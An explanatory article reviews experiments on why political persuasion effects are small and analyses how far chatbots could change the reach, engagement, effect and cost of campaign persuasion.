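# Which limits on human persuasion a machine could remove, and which belong to the audience

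## Why persuasion effects are usually small

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people think or do by communicating with them. Political campaigns, advertisers, charities and health agencies all try it on large numbers of people. Social scientists have been measuring the results since the 1940s, and most of the changes they find are small. Part of the reason may lie with the persuaders and part with their audience. The distinction matters more now that computer programs can hold a conversation, because a machine might escape some human limits without making an audience more willing to listen.

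### How researchers measure persuasion

A persuasion effect is the difference in average opinion or behaviour between people who received a persuasive message and a comparable control group who did not. The control group shows what would have happened without the message. Opinions drift and respond to news, and a campaign that measured only the people it targeted would count those changes as its own effect. Researchers make the groups comparable by assigning people at random, so that the groups differ only by chance and by whether they received the message.

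Suppose a campaign sends canvassers door to door to talk to 1,000 voters about a candidate and leaves a control group of another 1,000 alone. On election day, 520 of the canvassed voters (52 percent) choose the candidate, compared with 500 (50 percent) in the control group. The persuasion effect is the difference between those percentages, 2 percentage points. The same 20 extra votes are also a 4 percent increase over the control group's 500, which sounds bigger. The campaign held 50 conversations for each extra vote.

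Even this modest result is uncertain. Chance alone often produces a gap of a couple of points between groups of this size, and the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about −2.4 to +6.4 points. Researchers can't distinguish a useful effect from no effect with one experiment of 2,000 people, so they combine many experiments in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to the more precise studies.

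The setting of the experiment also matters. In a survey experiment, participants are recruited and usually paid to see a message or have a conversation and then answer questions, so the researcher can largely count on their attention. In a field experiment, the message reaches people in ordinary life, where they can throw the leaflet away or leave the door shut. If canvassers visit 1,000 homes, only 250 people answer, and support across all 1,000 rises by half a point, then the effect on those who answered was 2 points. Field researchers often report this larger figure, the effect among people the campaign reached. Because it adjusts for unopened doors, they are a less likely explanation when the effect is zero.

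### The minimal-effects view

The idea that campaigns convert few people is older than these experiments. In 1940 Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet had the same 600 or so voters in Erie County, Ohio, interviewed every month from May to November, as Franklin Roosevelt ran against Wendell Willkie. Lowery and De Fleur (1983) report in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* that about half the voters had made up their minds by May. The campaign "activated" perhaps 14 percent, leading them to the choice their class, religion and place of residence already predicted. About 8 percent switched sides, and a large share ignored the campaign in the media altogether. Klapper (1957), in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, concluded more generally that mass media mostly reinforce the opinions people already hold. People choose what to read and hear, interpret it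 to suit themselves and remember the parts they like, and Klapper compared these habits to a "protective net". The sociologist Elihu Katz wrote that Klapper's 1960 book on the subject "codified the field".

The Erie County study had no control group, because the whole county lived through the campaign. Its 8 percent figure therefore counts everyone who switched, whatever the reason. Gitlin's *Media Sociology* raised a different complaint, that Lazarsfeld's school had looked for short-term, measurable effects on individuals and had concluded from those that the media matter little to public opinion. Randomized experiments supply the missing control group, but they do much less to address Gitlin's complaint, since most of them also measure individuals over days or weeks.

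### Forty-nine field experiments

By the 2000s, many reviewers of the research had rejected the minimal-effects view. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) revived a strong version of it. Kalla and Broockman gathered 40 field experiments on how mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television and online advertising affect which candidates Americans choose. A few were natural experiments, in which circumstances rather than a researcher decided who got the message. To find unpublished work, they wrote to mailing lists and to the researchers behind most of the studies they had already found.

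| Contest and timing | Average effect, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

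For contact close to a general election, Kalla and Broockman's average estimate amounts to one voter persuaded in about 800, or one in about 175 on the most optimistic reading. They call this zero for practical purposes. Single estimates range from −30 to +24 points, but those extremes come from very small studies, and the overall scatter is about what chance would produce if the true effect were zero. Publication bias, in which null results go unpublished, would push the average up, and their search found at least five null experiments that nobody had written up.

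The estimates in the other rows are less certain than the first, except for ballot measures. The average for primaries is large, but its interval includes zero. The interval for early contact also includes zero, but no longer does when the researchers exclude a single study that tested seven kinds of advertising (3.16 points, from 1.34 to 4.99).

The older studies also left the effect of face-to-face conversation uncertain, though it ought to be the most persuasive kind of contact. The eight existing studies of personal contact near a general election found an average effect of −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organization. Its staff first recruited voters into online surveys with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that few people would connect the survey with a later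 visitor. Canvassers then visited with either a campaign script or a placebo script on another subject. Both scripts opened the same way, so the researchers could limit the comparison to people who had answered the door. Only those people received the follow-up surveys.

In the experiments that measured opinion during the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, with a margin of roughly 2 points either way. Pooling these experiments with older studies of personal contact gave an average effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. A campaign that can hold only a few thousand conversations can reasonably treat that effect as zero. But the data do not rule out an effect at the top of the interval, about one voter in 60, which would matter a lot to anyone who could hold millions of conversations.

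Kalla and Broockman tested whether Working America was simply bad at persuasion and found evidence that it was not. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, its canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, nearly three times the average for a primary. They gained 6 points in a special election in Washington State, at least at first, and their turnout effort in North Carolina did 43 percent better than earlier research would predict. Visits from other canvassers don't explain the small effects either, since the vast majority of voters had received no other persuasive visit.

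### The two exceptions

Effects did appear in general elections under two conditions, one of which was early contact followed by immediate measurement. Canvassing in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by 5.9 points. When the researchers went back to the same voters around election day, the effect was −0.2 points. The same canvassing programme, run again in the closing weeks, had an effect of −0.8 points. Television advertising for Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas produced a gain of 5.4 points that faded within a week, and advertising that ran later had no detectable effect.

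Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern by how much information voters already have. Early in a race, a canvasser can raise a consideration that is new to voters or remind them of a familiar one. By October, the news has covered both sides, and most people decide by the party label on the ballot. Primaries and ballot measures have no such label, which would explain the larger effects there. Timing may also partly explain why field experiments mostly find no effect while survey experiments often find one, since survey researchers tend to work outside live campaigns and ask their questions immediately after delivering the message.

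The other condition was that a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and campaigners made an unusual effort to find the voters who would object to it. In Oregon in 2008, a pro-choice group surveyed voters, picked out those who shared its view, and mailed them the incumbent Republican senator's record on abortion, which many of them had misunderstood. The mailer moved votes by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. The flyers seemed to make Black voters more likely to support his opponent and white voters less likely to. The organization had not foreseen this, and it took many white voters off its lists after seeing the experiment's results.

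Targeting of this kind can help. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading*, estimate that in one state it gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. That is large compared with one in 800, but it deserves some suspicion. The evidence on the retargeted canvassing came from before-and-after comparisons of voters whom the organization had chosen to visit, not from random assignment, and the researchers warn that the few positive results near election day could be flukes.

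Kalla and Broockman's conclusion is also narrower than "campaigns don't work", because most of the experiments measure one additional contact rather than a whole campaign, few cover television or online advertising, and none tests what happens when a candidate changes position. Better methods may also exist. They mention recent work similar to deep canvassing, which uses long conversations built on non-judgmental listening and personal stories, as a sign that faster change is sometimes possible.

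### Persuader or audience

An average persuasion effect near zero could come from weak persuaders or from an audience that is hard to persuade. A limit is a persuader constraint if a better or cheaper persuader would ease it for the same audience, and an audience limit if it would remain no matter who did the persuading.

The most obvious constraint on persuaders is time. Every doorstep conversation takes up part of somebody's evening, so campaigns ration them. One experiment in the meta-analysis sent the candidate to the door and recorded a gain of nearly 21 points (with an interval from 0.3 to 41), but a candidate can only knock on so many doors. People also tire, and the last voter of the evening may get a worse conversation than the first. A canvasser knows the script and perhaps not much beyond it, so an unexpected objection may get a feeble answer. Some canvassers are presumably much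 better than others, and a campaign can't copy its best one. Campaigns also learn slowly. Working America had to run expensive field experiments before it could tell which voters were responding. And tailoring, fitting the message to the person, is crude. The organization's script asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then addressed that issue, yet the North Carolina flyer still went to people whom it moved in the wrong direction.

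The limits that belong to the audience are inattention, commitment and forgetting. Many voters in Erie County paid the campaign no attention, and half had decided before it began. The Ohio voters who changed their views in August had changed them back by November. Audiences may also grow warier of messages as they receive more of them.

Any forecast about machines depends heavily on which of these limits keeps the effect small. Suppose a program can hold a million conversations for what a campaign now pays for 10,000. At one vote per 800 conversations, the yield rises from about 12 votes to 1,250. If the true effect close to an election is zero because party loyalty has already settled voters' choices, the million conversations yield nothing. If the main obstacle is the expense of finding the few voters who could be persuaded, as in Oregon, the gain could exceed a hundredfold, because the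 program could also find those voters. Several limits can also apply at once, so a program that doubled the immediate effect of a conversation would still change few votes on election day if voters forgot the conversation within a week.

Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that some limits on persuasion belong to the audience and others to the persuader. The same organization, with the same staff writing its scripts, moved voters by 11 points in a Philadelphia primary but had no measurable effect in the last weeks of a general election, which is hard to explain by the quality of the canvassers. But the Oregon voters were persuadable in the middle of a general election, and the cost of finding them kept most campaigns from reaching them. Nearly all these experiments also compare some contact with none. They do not compare an ordinary canvasser with one who never tires, has read everything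 and has already spoken to a million other voters, because no campaign in 2016 could have sent such a canvasser.

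## How to tell a persuader's limit from an audience's limit

A campaign that changes few minds may have failed at any of several points. Perhaps its messages went to few people, or most recipients ignored them, or the people it persuaded had forgotten by the following month. To see where the effect went missing, it helps to write the result as a product:

*lasting opinion change = people reached × engagement rate × effect per engaged person × retention*

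A campaign's effect is how many more people hold the opinion it promotes at some later date because of it. The distinction between engagement and effect comes from the political scientist John Zaller, who in 1992 separated a "receive" step in persuasion from an "accept" step. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applied Zaller's distinction to chatbots.

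Reach is the number of people a message is delivered to, which can be measured from the records of a postal service or an advertising platform. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

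The engagement rate is the share of people reached by a message who attend to it or reply. Researchers have to observe it in the field. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot, an engagement rate of about 0.4 percent. The rate also depends on what counts as engaging. In a second round, the researchers offered $1 for a conversation, and 102 people said something, but only 73 of them said anything more, and in the median conversation the person said nothing.

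The effect per engaged person is the persuasion effect among people who pay attention, and researchers usually estimate it with a survey experiment. Retention is the share of that effect still measurable later, so estimating it requires measuring the same people again.

The multiplication is exact if each factor describes only the people remaining after the previous one, and if a message has no effect on those who ignore it. Suppose a town library invites 100,000 residents to an online chat about longer opening hours.

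| Case | Reached | Engagement rate | Effect per engaged person | Retention | Lasting change, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 2% | 10 points | 30% | 60 |
| Persuader twice as good | 100,000 | 2% | 20 points | 30% | 120 |
| Twice as good, hardly anyone replies | 100,000 | 0.02% | 20 points | 30% | 1.2 |
| Twice as good, nearly all forgotten | 100,000 | 2% | 20 points | 1% | 4 |
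| Ten times the reach, a tenth of the engagement | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 10 points | 30% | 60 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so what matters is how far each one can rise. Retention of 30 percent can rise a little more than threefold before it reaches 100 percent. If 40 percent of residents already favour longer hours, the effect can't exceed 60 points, six times its starting value. Engagement at 2 percent could in principle rise fiftyfold, but people have other demands on their time. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to go on consuming little political news however widely others use AI, and expect lasting opinion change at scale to stay difficult. In terms of the formula, they expect engagement and retention to stay low whatever happens to the effect. This is a forecast, and the factors still need to be measured.

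### Changing one side at a time

To find out whether the persuader or the audience limits a factor, a researcher can change one, keep the other the same, and see whether the factor changes.

The most direct design assigns persuaders at random. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a website randomly paired each arriving participant with a human persuader or an AI model, without saying which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. The audience, issue and medium were the same for human and AI persuaders, so the audience is unlikely to explain why the AI models out-persuaded every class of human in the study.

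Many experiments that swap a human persuader for a machine change other things too. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues assigned 5,198 people to a chatbot arguing for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher did about equally well. But only the chatbot could reply to people, and only the video showed a face, so these advantages may have cancelled out. In a cleaner comparison within the same experiment, the chatbot introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as a schoolteacher. The difference in effect was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033.

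A tie is also weaker evidence than a difference. Two persuaders may tie because the audience can't be persuaded any further, or because both are equally mediocre. A second 2025 experiment compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements and again found that the chatbots were no more persuasive. Then Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. These models outperformed the advertisements, so the 2025 tie did not mark the audience's limit.

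Changing the audience is harder to do well. Working America's contrasting results in a primary and a general election suggest an audience limit, but nobody assigned voters to the two elections at random. A researcher can randomize when a message arrives but not the recipient's party. The measuring scale can also create a false audience limit. Someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale of agreement can rise by only 5 points, however good the argument.

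The handicap design works backwards from a persuader that is already ahead. The researcher removes one of its advantages and checks whether the lead goes too. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI models to the typing speed of expert debaters and shortened the messages to match, after which the models did no better than the debaters. Getting the length right took some care, because models told to write about 50 words often wrote more or fewer. The researchers therefore reset the instruction every day, using

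*today's target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)*

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If E is 50 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of the sample, the target for the rest is (50 − 30) / 0.5, or 40 words. The handicap changed speed and length together, so it can't separate the two. It also can't establish that a human who somehow wrote faster would gain as much as the machine lost.

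Varying the dose means giving some people more of the same persuasion than others, say three conversations instead of one. If the effect keeps growing with the dose, the audience could still be persuaded further and the persuader was supplying too little. If it levels off, more of the same persuasion won't help. The researcher has to set the dose, since people who choose to talk for longer are probably already more interested. Comparing different studies is a poor substitute because they differ in more than dose. In the 2025 experiments, the three-minute video raised support for the tuition policy by about 16 points, and a 43-second advertisement in the second experiment raised it by about 19. This doesn't show that length has no effect, because the two films had different content and were shown to different samples three months apart.

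A budget experiment varies how much money a campaign gets and lets the campaign decide how to spend it, so it tests the whole chain at once. Researchers often report the result as an advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales or votes for a one percent change in advertising. With an elasticity of 0.1, a campaign that spends 10 percent more gets about 1 percent more sales. An elasticity near zero means that a shortage of money was not the main constraint, but it doesn't identify what was. Researchers need to assign budgets at random too, because campaigns otherwise spend most where they expect a close contest.

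Recontacting people measures retention, and combining it with a swap can indicate whether forgetting is the persuader's limit or the audience's. Five weeks after the first 2025 experiment, the chatbot's effect had fallen from 0.363 scale points to 0.206 and the teacher's from 0.349 to 0.196. A little over half of each effect remained, so forgetting looks like the audience's limit, at least for these two persuaders. The evidence is loose, because a rough calculation puts a margin of about 20 percentage points on each of these shares and about a third of the participants never came back. Estimates of the share that remains are safer when both measurements come from the same people, as they did when Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants after five to ten months.

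### From the survey to the field

Effects from survey experiments tend to shrink outside them. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) tested this against a real announcement. In April 2007 the trustees of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, were due to report on its finances. The month before, two polling firms showed 547 people a short passage with the facts the researchers expected in the report, including the year the money would run out. After the real announcement, the firms asked the same questions of people who had never seen the passage.

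The researchers estimated the effect of the news coverage by subtracting the change in answers among people unlikely to have seen it from the change among people likely to have seen it. They ran a similar comparison on a new citizenship test in 2008. The survey passages increased knowledge and changed attitudes, but the real announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. They did affect people who had seen the coverage, but less than the surveys implied and sometimes in the opposite direction. Inattention therefore explains much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The comparison is imperfect because people choose whether to follow the news.

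Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, came closer to changing only the setting. They randomly assigned 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, half to a laboratory experiment and half to a field experiment. They offered the laboratory half $30 to visit a campus, where some read four stories from the local paper. In the field half, 3,000 households got the paper free on Sundays for a month, and everyone received a questionnaire by post. The effects were significantly larger in the laboratory.

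The researchers give three reasons, and each affects a different part of the formula. A laboratory nearly forces people to read, which pushes engagement towards 100 percent. People who know they are being studied may concentrate harder or give the answer they think the researchers want, which inflates the effect. The questions also come minutes after the story instead of days, before people can forget much. When the researchers compared people with more similar delays, the gap narrowed.

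No single discount converts an effect measured in a survey into the effect of a real advertising campaign. Experts whom Chen and colleagues consulted for their 2025 paper thought that anything from 1 to 60 percent of the survey effect might remain. An analyst can also easily apply the discount twice. If it already allows for people who ignore the message, multiplying by an engagement rate removes those people again.

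### Ratings of persuasiveness

Asking people how persuasive a message seems takes much less effort than measuring whether it changes anyone's mind. OpenAI rated political persuasion by its o1 model a "medium risk" based mainly on raters' impressions, and Chen and colleagues criticize it for that. When the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages in 2018, he found that the message people rated as more persuasive was the more effective one in only 58 percent of pairs, which is not significantly better than chance.

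A message's rating can't stand in for the third factor of the formula, even though ratings correlate with attitudes. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes, and concluded that ratings are useful for choosing messages. But that correlation is between individuals. A person who rates a message highly also tends to hold the attitude it promotes, which would be true if sympathetic people simply liked the message more. A campaign needs to know which of two messages works better. Suppose message A gets an average rating of 70 and leaves its readers at 55 on the attitude scale, while message B gets 60 and leaves comparable readers at 65. The correlation between individuals can still be strongly positive within each group,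 but a campaign that chose by rating would pick the wrong message.

### The people who reply

Multiplying four separately measured factors also assumes that changing one doesn't change the others. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are eager to talk, and that a conversation would raise support by 10 percentage points among them but by only 2 among the other 900. If only the eager people reply, the campaign gains 10 supporters. If a small payment then brings in 400 of the others, engagement rises fivefold, and multiplying would give a gain of 50 supporters. The actual gain is 18, because the average effect falls from 10 points to 3.6. Multiplying can also underestimate the gain, if most of the eager people already agree with the campaign.

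In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the transcripts suggested that paid survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who arrived through Meta advertisements. However, *Generalizing toward Nonrespondents* (Moniz et al., 2024) reports broadly similar effects in survey experiments for eager and reluctant participants. This is reassuring about people who need some coaxing to answer a survey, but it is weaker evidence about the 99.6 percent of people who see an advertisement for a chatbot and never write to it.

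A researcher could in principle avoid the problem by randomizing the invitation and later surveying everyone, including those who ignored it. But with engagement of 0.4 percent, an effect of 10 points and retention of 30 percent, the invited and uninvited groups would differ by only 0.012 percentage points. An experiment would need about 270 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Kalla and Broockman's placebo script partly avoids this difficulty, but they then measure the effect only on people who open their doors.

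## Counting the cost of a contact

Human persuaders want wages, and a computer program can hold a conversation for a few cents. Cost therefore looks like the easiest persuader constraint for a machine to remove. But a campaign also has to pay to get somebody to listen, and a cheaper persuader doesn't bring that price down. If D is the cost of delivering one invitation to talk, e is the engagement rate and W is the cost of the persuader's work in one conversation, then

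*cost per conversation = D / e + W*

A campaign that sends text messages at 4 cents each and gets replies from 2 percent of recipients pays $2 for every reply. If a worker on $20 an hour then spends 12 minutes on the conversation, that adds $4, for a total of $6. A program that handled the conversation for 5 cents would cut the total to $2.05, but even a cheaper program could not take it below $2. If the reply rate were 0.2 percent, each reply would cost $20, and the program would only cut the total from $24 to $20.05.

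The cost per persuaded person is the cost of a conversation divided by its lasting effect. If conversations raise support by 5 percentage points, one conversation in 20 gains a supporter, so at $2.05 per conversation each supporter costs $41.

### What campaigns pay to reach people

Many of the published prices for campaign contact come from research on turnout, or whether people vote, rather than on whom they choose. The political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber compared the main methods in their 2004 book *Get Out the Vote!* and found that door-to-door canvassing worked best. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cost of Door-to-Door Canvassing is $19 Per Vote, Research Finds* (2004) reports that leaflets came next, followed by direct mail and then phone calls, with automated calls and mass e-mails last. In Roll Call's *Want Higher Turnout?* (2004), Green estimated that canvassing raises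 turnout by 7 to 12 percentage points. At $19 per extra vote, one doorstep conversation costs roughly $1.30 to $2.30.

Those are old prices, and wages make up most of them. Voter Gravity's *Why We Love Voter Canvassing (And You Should Too)*, a blog post from a campaign-software vendor with a commercial interest in canvassing, gives $15 per vote for canvassers paid $10 an hour. At $20 an hour, the same work would cost $30 per vote. Votes also cost more in big elections. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, which reanalyzes 240 experiments from the 2019 edition of Green and Gerber's book, says that contact does less for turnout in midterm and presidential elections, when voters are already paying attention and hearing from others.

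Changing a vote costs far more than getting a supporter to the polls. Kalla and Broockman found that contact near a general election persuaded, on average, about one voter in 800. At that rate, even if each conversation costs only $1.30, persuading one voter costs more than $1,000.

Much of a canvasser's wage goes on finding somebody to talk to. In six canvassing experiments summarized by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials, canvassers reached 14 to 45 percent of the households on their lists. The wage covers the walking and the unanswered doors as well as the talking, and a chatbot that replaced the canvasser would lose the access to voters that this work provides. Phone callers don't walk, but they also spend time on calls that nobody answers. A caller paid $20 an hour who completed eight conversations in that hour would cost $2.50 per conversation.

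Mail and texts need hardly any labour per recipient. KPBS's *The new robocall* (2024) put the cost of sending a single message to likely voters across San Diego at $170,000 to $200,000 by post and $15,000 to $20,000 by text. Texts cost a few cents each. At 4 cents a text, these totals imply that a piece of mail costs 34 to 53 cents.

Advertisements are cheaper still per showing, though the price varies a lot. YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings according to Google's data, but campaign practitioners told Chen and colleagues that $50 was more realistic in the 2024 American election. On Facebook, the Australian Labor Party paid about A$17 per thousand in 2022 and the smaller United Australia Party about A$42, according to *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025).

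| Contact | What the money buys | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doorstep canvassing | One conversation | $1.30–2.30 (2004 prices) |
| Phone call | One conversation | $2.50 (assuming $20 an hour, eight conversations) |
| Direct mail | One piece delivered | 34–53 cents |
| Text message | One message delivered | 4 cents |
| Video advertisement | One showing | 0.3–5 cents |

The canvasser's $2 buys a person's attention, while the advertiser's 5 cents may pay for a showing to someone who has left the room. Attention is expensive to buy through advertisements. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports on social media advertisements that urged people to follow reliable health sources. Each showing cost about 3 cents, but each click cost between $2.17 and $4.19, and one campaign spent $244 to gain two followers. Green told Columbia Magazine that a "buyer's illusion" leads campaigns to assume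 that anything very cheap must be cost-effective.

### The price of a conversation with a chatbot

Chen and colleagues combined the cost of getting attention with the effect of the message, and compared chatbots with advertisements on both. Their first experiment had ended in a tie between a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher. The video's length may have given the human side an advantage, since campaigns usually buy 30 or 60 seconds. For the second experiment, in March 2025, they used real campaign advertisements of the usual length and a newer model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They assigned each of 5,267 people to one of three policies and to a chatbot, an advertisement or an unrelated video.

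The chatbot raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, and the advertisement raised it by 19.1. The chatbot raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 12.5 points, compared with 9.7 for the advertisement. The advertisement had the larger effect on support for letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as, at 9.8 points to the chatbot's 6.0. Averaged over all three policies, the gap was a tenth of a point, with a standard error of 1 point. On the full five-point scale of agreement, the advertisements had a small but statistically significant lead. So the chatbots, which typically wrote about 280 words over five messages, did no better than a video advertisement lasting a minute or less.

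With the effects roughly equal, the comparison comes down to the price of an audience. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of finding people to talk to a chatbot:

- They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat. This produced 55 conversations in which the person typed something, at $3.63 each. Running the model added about 5 cents, for a total of $3.68.
- They ran the Meta advertisements again, offering $1 for a conversation. Advertising and gift cards came to $264.35 and produced 102 conversations, at $2.64 each including the model.
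- On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, they put the price of a conversation at $2.39, including the participant's payment, the site's fee and the model.

They assumed a conversation had a lasting effect of 5 points, based on the first experiment's follow-up after about five weeks. Dividing each price by 0.05 gives $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter.

For the advertisement, they started from the same 5 points but assumed that only 1 percent of the effect would remain when people saw it outside a survey, with nobody telling them to pay attention. That leaves 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter in 2,000. At $50 per thousand showings, persuading one voter costs $100.

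Paying people on Meta saves less than it appears to. The researchers gave gift cards to 168 people, including many who wrote nothing. If we count only the 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least twice, each one cost $3.67, and the cost per persuaded voter rises from $53 to $73.

The model accounts for very little of any of these prices. Its 5 cents is 1.4 percent of the $3.68, and nearly all the rest paid for getting 55 people to type something. If the model had been free, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen from $74 to $73.

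The saving on labour still matters, because a human in the chatbot's place would have cost much more than 5 cents. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some idea of how much. Professional canvassers earned £140 an hour and conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so the canvasser's side of a conversation cost about £33. Crowd workers, on £12 an hour, cost £2.80. The people they tried to persuade also earned about £12 an hour. Replacing the canvasser with a program that costs a few pence would cut the total from about £35 to £3, while replacing the crowd worker would cut it roughly in half. The canvassers' rate was set high to get the best out of them, so the larger saving probably overstates what a campaign would gain.

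### Applying the same discount to both

One unequal assumption determines the result of the comparison between $100 and $74. Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement keeps 1 percent of its survey effect in the real world and that a conversation keeps all of it. They list this among the limitations of the exercise.

The 1 percent was the lowest answer in their survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. The median answer was 14 percent. Working through the sums at several discounts gives:

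| Share of survey effect that survives | Video advertisement | Chatbot, via unpaid Meta invitation | Chatbot, via Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 | $48 |
| 60% (highest expert answer) | $1.67 | $123 | $80 |
| 14% (median) | $7 | $526 | $341 |
| 1% (lowest) | $100 | $7,360 | $4,780 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement's price from the bottom row and the chatbot's from the top row. In any single row, the advertisement is far cheaper.

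The conversation and the advertisement probably belong in different rows. Someone who has clicked on an invitation and typed a message is already paying attention, whereas a YouTube viewer may be ignoring the advertisement. The experts were also asked about an advertisement one day after viewing, not about a chatbot. A conversation should therefore keep more of its effect, and $526 is probably too pessimistic. But a conversation at $3.68 costs about 74 times as much as a showing at 5 cents, so if their effects in the survey were equal, the conversation has to keep 74 times as large a share to be as cost-effective. If advertisements keep 1 percent, that share is 74 percent. Conversations would have to work better in ordinary life than they did in the survey if advertisements keep more than about 1.4 percent.

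Chen and colleagues defend their guess of 1 percent for advertisements by pointing to the minimal effects of real campaigns and to experts' habit of overrating persuasion. Kalla and Broockman's average of 0.13 points near a general election is about 2.6 percent of the 5-point survey effect, much closer to 1 percent than to 14. But at 2.6 percent, the advertisement would cost $38 per persuaded voter, less than any of the chatbot prices. This check is rough, because Kalla and Broockman's average covers mail, calls and canvassing as well as advertising, and measures support for candidates instead of policies.

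Other inputs matter less. In the appendix to the 2025 paper, the five-week effect on the tuition question is about 7 points, not 5, for both the chatbot and the teacher's video. Using 7 would lower every price in the table by a little over a quarter. Using Google's advertised prices instead of $50 per thousand would make the advertisement 6 to 19 times cheaper.

Better chatbots would help more. In 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer models raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If that advantage of about 50% lasted, a conversation would need to keep 49 times the advertisement's share instead of 74 times. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and didn't test whether anyone would talk to the newer models unpaid.

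The comparison at scale also depends on the discount, meaning the share of the persuasive effect assumed to survive. Chen and colleagues estimated that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. Showing the paid Meta invitation to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, if people kept responding at the same rate. Recruiting Prolific's 110,000 American users would yield only 5,500 votes. The Meta chatbot therefore wins more votes than the video, but the two totals use different discounts. If 14 percent of the effect survives in both cases, the video wins about 294,000 votes and the Meta chatbot about 8,000.

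The response rate may be lower at that scale. A university placed the invitations, and Chen and colleagues note that universities tend to get higher response rates than other survey sponsors.

### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns have since started to text voters invitations to talk with chatbots. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson explained in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) that a person usually writes and sends the opening message. The chatbot takes over when a voter replies, so it saves labour only on the voters who answer.

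Few people who receive a campaign text from a chatbot have a conversation with it. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients, or 1.7 percent, had a back-and-forth conversation with the chatbot, his campaign told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains such chatbots, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2 percent. At 4 cents a text, sending costs about $2.30 per conversation for Parsi and $3.40 for Vector's clients, before any software fee. These costs are surprisingly close to what Chen and colleagues paid through Meta and Prolific, given how different the channels are.

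These figures come from a campaign and a vendor with a product to sell. Nobody has audited them, and they count conversations rather than changed minds. They also depend on what counts as a reply. Vector's Marty Santalucia told KERA News in July that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, but the firm had by then sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 percent of the number of texts. Both claims could be true if the firm texts the same people several times, or if many replies never turn into conversations, but a campaign that budgeted on the higher figure would get far fewer conversations than it expected. These rates also may not last as voters receive more such texts.

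Even at these rates, the program saves a lot of work. At 12 minutes each, 35,000 conversations would take people 7,000 hours, which is $140,000 at $20 an hour. A program at 5 cents a conversation would cost $1,750. The 3 million texts would cost about $120,000 either way, so the total bill falls by a little more than half. A campaign that relies on volunteers saves less money but may gain more conversations, since few campaigns can find 7,000 hours of volunteer time.

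### Exposure and persuasiveness

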